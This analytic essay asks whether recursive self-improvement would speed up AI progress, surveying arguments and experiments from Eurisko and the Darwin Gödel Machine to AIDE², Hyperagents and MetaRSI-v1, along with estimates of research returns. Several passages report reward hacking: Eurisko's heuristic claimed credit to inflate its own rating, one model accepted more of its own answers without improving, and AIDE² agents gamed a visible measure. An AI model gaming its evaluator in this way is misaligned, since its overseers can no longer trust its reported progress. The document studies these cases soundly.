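Yudkowsky attributes Engelbart's failure to weak "recursivity", meaning that a competitor's output was slow to become an input to its next round of work. The limiting-factor calculation supports him. If editing takes a fifth of a programmer's day, a tool that makes editing instantaneous raises output by only a quarter. Engelbart's team still had to think at its old speed, whereas an AI researcher would speed up the thinking too. A company with hundreds of thousands of AI copies might also produce thousands of small insights by itself, although copies of one model share the same blind spots.

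Engelbart is a single case, and Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one team could leave everyone else behind. He observes that the gains from farming and industry were spread less unequally than those from some earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors. Both transitions raised the growth rate of the whole economy without putting a single team in charge. If AI improvements leak in the same way, no company may pull far ahead, but the whole field could still progress ten times faster. Hanson's argument therefore counts heavily against one system outrunning the world, but much less against a high acceleration factor for the industry.

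### Thorstad on sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires growth that is both extremely fast and long-lasting. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims are implausible enough to need very strong evidence, and finds that their defenders have not provided it.

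Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model extended the growth along a hyperbola and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion. The early acceleration was real, but it was poor evidence of how long it would last.

Thorstad gives further reasons to expect AI's growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and he finds it implausible that mining, factory construction and energy supply could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits also rule out some improvements, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

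The fourth reason is that performance rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

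This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points ahead should score about a hundred. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system has become at research, which is what matters for acceleration.

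Thorstad is more convincing about Chalmers's example of Turing. The example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many generations of machines.

Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An acceleration factor of 5 that lasted three years would bring fifteen years of progress without requiring growth to continue through many orders of magnitude. His case is strong against an asymptote, but it does not rule out a short and drastic speed-up.

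### Naam's case against a runaway loop

By September 2026 AI was already doing part of the research, so the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam could argue from measurements. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. If "stronger" refers to Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, that factor is now 0.1 to 0.2. Each gain then leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, and the whole chain adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the first gain.

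Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields, but he argues that real research is much harder than the tests forecasters rely on. Two months later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) developed this point by comparing METR's time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Naam uses the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation from public benchmarks put this at 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam's central estimate is about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes from Google's. When he compares the same models on both sides, the gap narrows to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

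He addresses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible, no system can reach 80 per cent, and the measured horizon will be too short. He also addresses the objection that Anthropic, which has released less detailed data, may be far ahead of the other two. A short horizon can still allow a useful speed-up, because a researcher can hand over one short task after another. But it suggests that people still have to divide up the work and check it, and that their time remains a limiting factor.

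Naam also expects each increase in AI capability to bring a smaller speed-up than the last. The table of coding speeds shows how this can happen. The usual reply is that AI will learn the other tasks too. If AI can speed up half of a cycle, the whole cycle can run at most 2 times as fast. At 80 per cent the limit is 5 times, and at 95 per cent it is 20. The last few tasks matter most, so a loop that is weak today could become much stronger shortly before full automation. It could also stay weak if there are a few tasks that AI can't speed up.

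His argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating has held up less well. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), who published Naam's September essay, urges some caution, noting that METR used Anthropic's own index of capability and data that outsiders cannot see.

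An unchanged pace would not prove that the factor was low, because progress might have slowed without AI. Naam himself argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that they may need better AI to do it. If he is right, a steady pace is weaker evidence of how much AI contributes.

Large numbers of automated researchers could also make up for their weaknesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, whereas automation could add the equivalent of millions. It cites preliminary evidence that the self-improvement loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, says Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic are behind this warning. Naam (2026), in *Can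 a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring such dramatic gains.

Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast take-off, and he predicts a year or more of rapid progress.

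### Checkable and open-ended research

The steps that stay slow may be those where a computer cannot check the answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. When AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

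The writer Eryk Salvaggio describes that experiment in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The agents received research questions from papers submitted to a major AI conference but not yet published. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design experiments, run them and assess the results. The human researchers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback or start again when an approach had plainly failed.

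Salvaggio connects this to how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics. But a person has to choose the problems and decide what counts as success, so Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. If a model writes the code, a program grades it and people choose what the program measures, then the "self" is the whole arrangement, including the people. To remove the people, a developer needs an automatic signal as good as their judgement for every part of the work.

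Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own speaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so without new input they tend to converge on the same ideas. The comparison overstates the problem if the agents can run experiments, because a training run can give a result that no copy expected. But it fits the agents in the study, which often failed to change their approach after receiving such results.

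The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI research is much easier to check than this suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he points out that developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements found on one narrow task also tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. Patel expects that once AI is good at AI research, a single year will bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

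One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work lies in finding a measure that a system cannot game. Patel replies that his measures track general ability. He adds that machine-learning researchers already make most improvements in training data without expertise in any other subject, mainly by filtering text better and generating synthetic text.

Patel and his critics are partly talking about different steps. With a good measure, a system can tell which of two finished models is better, but the agents in the study struggled earlier, when they had to choose a hypothesis and decide what evidence would settle it. Trial and error can make up for poor judgement when each trial takes little time and computing power, but not when each one is a training run that occupies a large share of a company's computers for months.

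Arvind Narayanan, one of Kapoor's co-authors, expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. In a September 2026 note, he argues that the remaining human work lies between those tasks, in steps that are essential but hard to define. He warns against equating automated tasks with an automated process or with faster progress. He also accepts that developers may soon overcome the weaknesses his team found in AI agents. If they do, his argument will depend on whether the work between the tasks is impossible to specify or whether nobody has yet tried to specify it.

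### AI progress and its effects on society

Writers on both sides often switch between discussing how fast AI improves and how fast it changes everything else. The philosopher Dan Williams separates these claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He lists imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and an imminent transformation of the world, and notes that each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone could accept that self-improvement is imminent without accepting that a transformation of the world is.

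Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change sets how fast society changes, though they expect AI itself to keep improving quickly. Their argument develops a position from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. This delays new treatments but does not directly affect the acceleration factor, because a company does not need a clinical trial to train its next model. Kapoor and colleagues also think analysis should start from a bottleneck. In medicine, the next step is to ask whether simulation or different rules could make drug testing faster.

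Narayanan gives the example of software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release new software only moderately faster. It is also unclear how much their users have gained. The example shows that automating one task may do little for the final result. It is less clear how well this applies to AI research, where a developer can test directly whether a new model is better without waiting for customers to adopt it.

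The two questions affect each other. Slow adoption would leave AI companies with less revenue to spend on chips, which could slow AI progress after a few years. But a low acceleration factor would not keep the effects on society small. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith writes that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion.

Some slow steps may also be deliberate. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because people need enough chances to check and redirect the work. In one of Luuk's digital simulations, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the steps needed slow authorisation. A company that keeps such checks accepts a lower acceleration factor, and a rival that drops them could move faster.

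## Whether programs that rewrite themselves keep improving

Yudkowsky expected a program with access to its own code to find one small improvement after another. Ord expects it to run short of them soon if the model inside it stays the same. Programmers have been building such programs since about 1980, so we can check these predictions against the results. The main test is whether later gains came faster than earlier ones, because a program can improve a great deal without its improvements compounding.

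### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers and then produced little of interest. Lenat thought its heuristics suited its early ideas but not its later ones, so he designed a successor, Eurisko, that could change them. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so a heuristic could edit other heuristics or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth" that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

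Eurisko is best known for designing the fleets Lenat used to win a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. He ran the program overnight and weeded out the poor results in the morning. In a 1983 paper, he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko about 40 per cent.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon had almost the highest possible worth rating. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Heuristics could have edited any safeguard he wrote in the same way, so he made a small part of the program that they could not change.

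Eurisko's new heuristics led to too few further ones to keep the process going. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM had worked because small changes to short pieces of code in its programming language often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. That advantage faded as the ideas became more complicated. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.

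In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, called a Gödel machine. It starts with a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal. It then searches through possible proofs, and rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing to search. The proof has to account for the better rewrites that further searching might find. If the machine's starting assumptions are true, an accepted change therefore cannot be a short-term gain that blocks a larger one. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

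Useful changes to a real AI system almost never come with such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how the underlying model learned to work, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with trial and error. It begins with one coding agent, a Python program through which a language model can edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code. Agents can change their scaffold, including its prompts and tools,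 but not the language model, the tests or the rules for choosing agents from the archive.

Zhang and colleagues scored the agents mainly on SWE-bench, a set of reported problems in real open-source software. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. Among other things, the agents wrote themselves a tool for replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

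In a comparison run where the original agent did all the editing, the score reached 39 per cent. So 19 of the 30 points could be gained without improving the editor, and letting better agents do the editing made the total gain about 1.6 times as large. It also made the editing more reliable, since 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent in the comparison run. This is good evidence that self-editing helps, although the SWE-bench figures seem to come from a single run of each version.

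When the original agent did all the editing, the gains tapered off quickly. The full version kept improving for longer, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the improvement sped up. They leave open whether a run of more than 80 rounds would have gained much more.

Some of the discoveries also worked with other models. The best scaffold raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model not used in the search, from 19 to 59.5 per cent. Gains transferred less well on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The search raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but the same scaffold gave two other models only about one extra point each. Much of o3-mini's gain probably came from fixing weaknesses specific to that model.

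### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best correct versions become the starting points for the next round. The models and the evaluator stay the same throughout.

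One of those programs was a kernel that DeepMind uses to train its Gemini models. A kernel is a piece of code that performs a particular calculation on a chip. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve made this kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so this is a small but real case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

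Suppose every loop cut training time by 1 per cent. Training time would halve after 69 loops, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If each loop meant training a new leading model, which Forethought puts at about three months, that would take about 17 years. If each loop also took 1 per cent less time than the one before, the 69 loops would take as long as 50 of the original length, or about 12.5 years. But if each loop were only a week-long search, with no new model to train, 69 loops would take about 16 months.

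The sum also assumes that each loop can save another 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If this saved 1 per cent of training time, the kernel originally accounted for only about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that. Savings from the other loops would have to come from elsewhere.

AlphaEvolve's other results for Google are similar one-off gains. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling tasks recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. This benefit continues every day but does not grow. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described uses ranging from physics to electricity grids. These show that the method is widely useful, but not whether its gains compound.

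In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Anyone with a suitable graphics chip can run it. In a passage quoted in *karpathy/autoresearch*, Karpathy says the agent "trains for 5 minutes, checks if the result improved, keeps or discards, and repeats". People write the agent's instructions with considerable help from AI.

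Karpathy ran the agent for two days on nanochat, his own small chatbot project, which he had already optimised. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports about 700 experiments and 20 improvements, or one in 35. *AutoResearch* puts the total gain in efficiency at 11 per cent, a little over half a per cent per improvement. In another run on larger hardware, described by Garry's List, the agent kept 29 changes out of 276. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the program on a model trained on his company's data and got a 19 per cent gain from 37 experiments, according to Fortune (2026). Shopify's gain may have come quickly because nobody had yet made the easy improvements there.

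A large commercial model does the research in *AutoResearch*, and its experiments change only nanochat, the small model it is training. *AutoResearch* describes the agent as improving itself, but a better nanochat does not help the agent design better experiments. Autoresearch shows how few resources an agent now needs to search for improvements, and its gains would compound only if somebody used them to build a better researcher.

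### Systems that can edit the improver

By 2026 several research groups had built systems that could also change how they look for changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues survey these systems in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a roadmap published in November 2026. They call the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes the "improver", and they warn that a series of better agents does not prove that the improver has got better. The systems they describe still cannot change part of their improver, usually the tests or the rules for accepting a change.

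The direct way to test whether an improver has got better is a swap test, in which researchers give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors they produce. Such tests are rare. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving AI. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four ran one. To show that gains compound, Chen and colleagues would require a series of swap tests in which the newer improver's advantage keeps growing.

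Three of the strongest systems in the roadmap have made comparisons of this kind.

The company Weco AI built **AIDE²** to improve an AI research agent. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner one, which then works on a set of machine-learning and programming tasks with a fixed dollar budget for each. The system accepts a rewrite if the inner agent's results on hidden data beat the best so far. During the main run, the language models, the tasks and the outer agent stayed the same.

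Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that the system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's own production agent, which people had worked on for two years. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run, so improvements became less frequent.

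The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If 100 equally good agents received random grades, about four, not counting the first, would be expected to beat every earlier grade. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, bringing the average for all three runs to 4.3. Tests not used to select the agents are stronger evidence. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent. However, the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

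Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's production agent in the same role. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same inner agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and Weco's after about 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

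*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that edits it into one program that can rewrite either part. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the method for choosing which earlier versions to build on in the main experiments. The program developed a memory of its past attempts and a way to track which changes had helped. On coding tasks it gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, so being able to edit the improver brought no obvious advantage there.

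The advantage appeared when the system moved to an unfamiliar task. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had developed while working on paper review and robot reward design, froze them, and had them build an agent to grade solutions to hard math problems. After 50 rounds, their agents scored 0.63, while the original improver's agents still scored 0, partly because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format. Transferring the improver alone produced nearly all of the benefit.

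Systems that began with an experienced improver lost most of their lead over longer runs in which the improvers could keep changing. After 200 rounds, they scored 0.64 and systems that began from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

**MetaRSI-v1** can change more of itself than the other two systems. It generates its own training data, edits its scaffold and trains a small set of weights added to the original model. A scheduler decides which of these to do next, and after each round another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The system does not control the final tests or the rules for releasing a new version. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, tried it on a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and averaged the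 scores from two programming tests and two sets of science and mathematics questions.

The first term raised the average by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then ran a swap test on the improved system, in which the original improver added another 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system had become better at improving itself.

It also shows that the gains slowed because, in Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose faster than optimisation power. The original improver gained 10.9 points in the first term and 4.9 in the second, so by this measure the work had become about 2.2 times as hard. The rewritten improver would have needed to be 2.2 times as good as the original to keep up the pace, but it was only about 1.5 times as good. By the fifth term, the gain had fallen to 1.4 points with a rewritten improver and 0.7 with the original.

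Rewriting the improver was still worthwhile. The system with the rewritten improver gained 26.2 percentage points over five terms, compared with 20.7 for the other system, and it passed 20 points after about two and a half terms instead of four. The comparison slightly favors the rewritten improver because the rewriting had a separate budget. Percentage points are also a rough measure of difficulty, since the last few questions on a test are usually harder than the first.

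### Why a fixed model or score causes a plateau

A scaffold helps a model use the abilities it has. If an agent often fails to test its code, an instruction to do so can improve its results a lot, but only once. As the scaffold gets better, more of the remaining failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning. The same model must also propose the next improvement, so the search for improvements is limited by the same gaps.

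Suppose a system starts with a score of 40, and no scaffold could raise its model above 70. One improver closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap in each round, and a better one closes 45 per cent. Their scores are about 60 and 65 after three rounds, and 69.2 and 69.9 after ten. The better improver gets close to 70 sooner, but it does not raise the limit. The results from Hyperagents look much like this, and the ignition test may show the same pattern.

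The strength of the underlying model may determine whether a program can improve by rewriting itself. STOP, a 2024 code-improving program that repeatedly rewrote its own code, got better on average with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Tan and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They call this kind of loop a "closed amplifier" because it can bring out and rearrange what a model knows but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. New information has to come from outside, for example from a document, an instrument or a person. They also count a test result as outside information, so their own loop is not completely closed. It is still unclear how much a system can learn from being told only whether it has passed.

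A fixed score can cause a plateau too. The same loop also ran on six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but could change only the scaffold. The table shows their average results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands.

| Round | Average score before | Points gained | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 7.3 | 37% |
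| 2 | 87.3 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 90.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

A score cannot pass 100 per cent, so the points gained had to decline somewhat. But the loop also removed a smaller share of the remaining failures each time. The four highest final scores were all between 93.6 and 94.7 per cent, so each of those models failed about five tasks. Different models rarely have such similar limits, so the test itself was probably limiting their scores. Even if a system had become much better at research at that point, its score could hardly have risen.

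Choosing agents by their current score can also hold back a search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always build on the current best agent, it reached 39.7 per cent rather than 50. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as approximating the ideal of the Gödel machine, which would consider the long-term effects of every change.

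Researchers could let the system change the score as well, but then it can raise the score without improving, as Eurisko's heuristic did. Chen and colleagues cite a modern case in which a model judged its own answers during training and accepted more and more of them, while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that every kind of self-improvement depends on how reliable its signal of improvement is.

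Access to the scoring code does not always lead to cheating. One of the scoring programs in AIDE² crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent added a patch that fixed this. The share of cases in which the agents gamed a visible measure also fell during the run, from 55 to 32 per cent, on a kind of task not used for selection. That is encouraging, but agents that game the measure in about a third of cases still need a scoring program they cannot edit.

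### Systems that also retrain their weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² and Hyperagents rewrote the scaffold around a language model but never changed the model's weights. AI companies make most of their progress by training new models, so these experiments leave out the largest source of improvement. A plateau in scaffold improvement is therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole would level off.

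The experiments suggest that a better model raises scores much more than self-improvement does. The small Qwen model scored 23.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench before any self-improvement and 31.9 per cent after one full term of MetaRSI-v1, a gain of about 8 points. The six leading models averaged 80 per cent with the same basic scaffold, about 56 points above the small model's starting score. Those models took far more computing power to train, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency, but it shows that the tasks were solvable and that the small model was the main limit.

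MetaRSI-v1 is the only one of the three newest systems that trains any weights. It starts from the same base model each time and adds a small number of weights, which takes little compute but limits how much the model can change. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if each system trained its successor from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues mention programs that became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves. People designed the learning method, which stayed fixed while the programs' weights changed. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the test keeps getting harder, and each game has a definite result. AI research has no such opponent, and its results are often slow and uncertain, so a system that trains its own successors might do much less well.

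Retraining also makes each round much longer, so the gains per round could be larger and still arrive more slowly. The experiments so far have measured how much each round of small edits adds, so we cannot use them to estimate the acceleration factor for a company that is training new models.

A proper test would repeat the swap test over several generations of models. An older and a newer AI system would each train a successor from the same starting point, with the same computing power, and researchers would check whether the newer system's advantage grew from one generation to the next. With leading models, a company would have to pay for an extra full training run each time to produce a model it expected to be worse.

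## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows

When MetaRSI-v1 rewrote its own improver, the difficulty of finding further gains grew faster than the improver's ability to find them. The same could happen to AI research as a whole. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, automated research keeps speeding up only if r is above 1. Researchers have estimated r from years when people did the research, and their central estimates for software range from about 0.8 to 4.

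### How researchers estimate r

An estimate needs a record of research effort and a record of efficiency over the same years. To measure efficiency, researchers usually choose a fixed level of performance and track how much compute a system needs to reach it. If the compute halves, efficiency has doubled. To measure effort, they usually count people or divide research spending by wages.

Here is an invented field in which both records are perfect:

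| End of year | Researcher-years of work so far | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 | 1 |
| 2020 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 400 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 800 | 18.4 |

Cumulative effort doubles three times while efficiency doubles 4.2 times (2^4.2 is about 18.4), so r is 4.2 ÷ 3, or 1.4. Real data points scatter, so the researcher fits a line to the logarithms of both columns, and the slope of that line is r.

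If the field also drew on 300 researcher-years of earlier work in a neighbouring subject, cumulative effort rose from 400 to 1,100 researcher-years. That is only 1.46 doublings, so r is 2.9. If instead half of the 4.2 doublings came from faster computers, which let the same people run more experiments, the researchers' own share is 2.1 doublings and r is 0.7. The same efficiency figures can therefore put r well above the threshold or below it, depending on these assumptions.

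When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and use Stockfish, an open-source chess program, to show that it can be badly wrong. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23 per cent a year. The naive method gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the research-growth equation to the detailed record gives 0.83.

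The naive method fails here because a field makes some progress even when effort is not growing. If Stockfish's developers had run the same number of tests every day, the program would still have improved, and dividing by an effort growth rate of zero would have made r infinite.

### The historical case for diminishing returns

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with results in the American economy and in several fields. Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom's figures for the whole economy imply an r of about 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much cumulative research. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. If AI software followed the same pattern, automated research would soon slow down.

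Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same data and got a similar r, about 0.25, but they could not rule out that research effort had made no difference. Effort and productivity rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ, the effect of adding researchers, from β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The low r is therefore reliable only for someone who already believes that this measure of effort drives productivity. That measure, from Bloom and colleagues, is spending on intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which is a rough proxy for the research behind a whole economy's growth.

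Bloom and colleagues also studied Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chips show that research can keep getting harder while r stays far above 1. Eth and Davidson, in their Forethought paper, cite estimates that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on semiconductor research, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. If r is 5, a field that wants to double performance every two years has to double its cumulative effort every ten. Its research spending keeps rising, but each doubling of cumulative effort still brings five doublings of performance, and a self-sustaining loop needs only one. Eth and Davidson think these figures are somewhat too high, because factories also gained from practice and growing size.

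### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. Two of them, SAT solvers and linear programming, are outside modern machine learning. SAT solvers look for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true, and linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits.

| Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
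| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Chess has by far the best data, with about 255 measurements of efficiency, but its measure of effort is computing. The data show how much extra tests improved the program, and the figure for extra programmers could be different.

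Each of the other four estimates combines a broad initial guess with a single figure for how fast efficiency grew. For SAT solvers, even that figure is indirect. Erdil and colleagues derived it from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper's report that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. Counting authors is also crude, since it gives a student's first paper the same weight as a decade of work by a leading researcher.

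Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, because its methods are closest to those of language models. They then raise their estimate of r for two reasons. Fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar techniques multiply the gains from better training, and including this effect might double r. Including new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But experimental compute also grew throughout the period and may explain some of the progress, so they lower their guess to about 0.5 to 2, with the threshold in the middle.

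Davidson and Houlden's later Forethought paper goes through the adjustments one at a time to reach the median of 1.2 in their simulation:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency measured in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the gain in capability from better training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experimental compute | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
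| Allow for returns falling by 2030 | 1.2 |

The fifth step adjusts r for a fixed stock of chips. Each new generation of computers has let researchers look for methods that work only at a larger scale, where nobody had yet taken the easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, they lose this source of easy discoveries. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9 ÷ 16, the ratio of two measured doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance at one fixed level, found 16 months.

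The adjustments almost triple the original figure and then cut the result by 70 per cent, so the final 1.2 is close to the measured 1.4 but depends mostly on judgement. The doubling in the second step is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, multiplying by 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0, and multiplying by 2.5 would give 1.5. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is just the median divided by three and multiplied by three.

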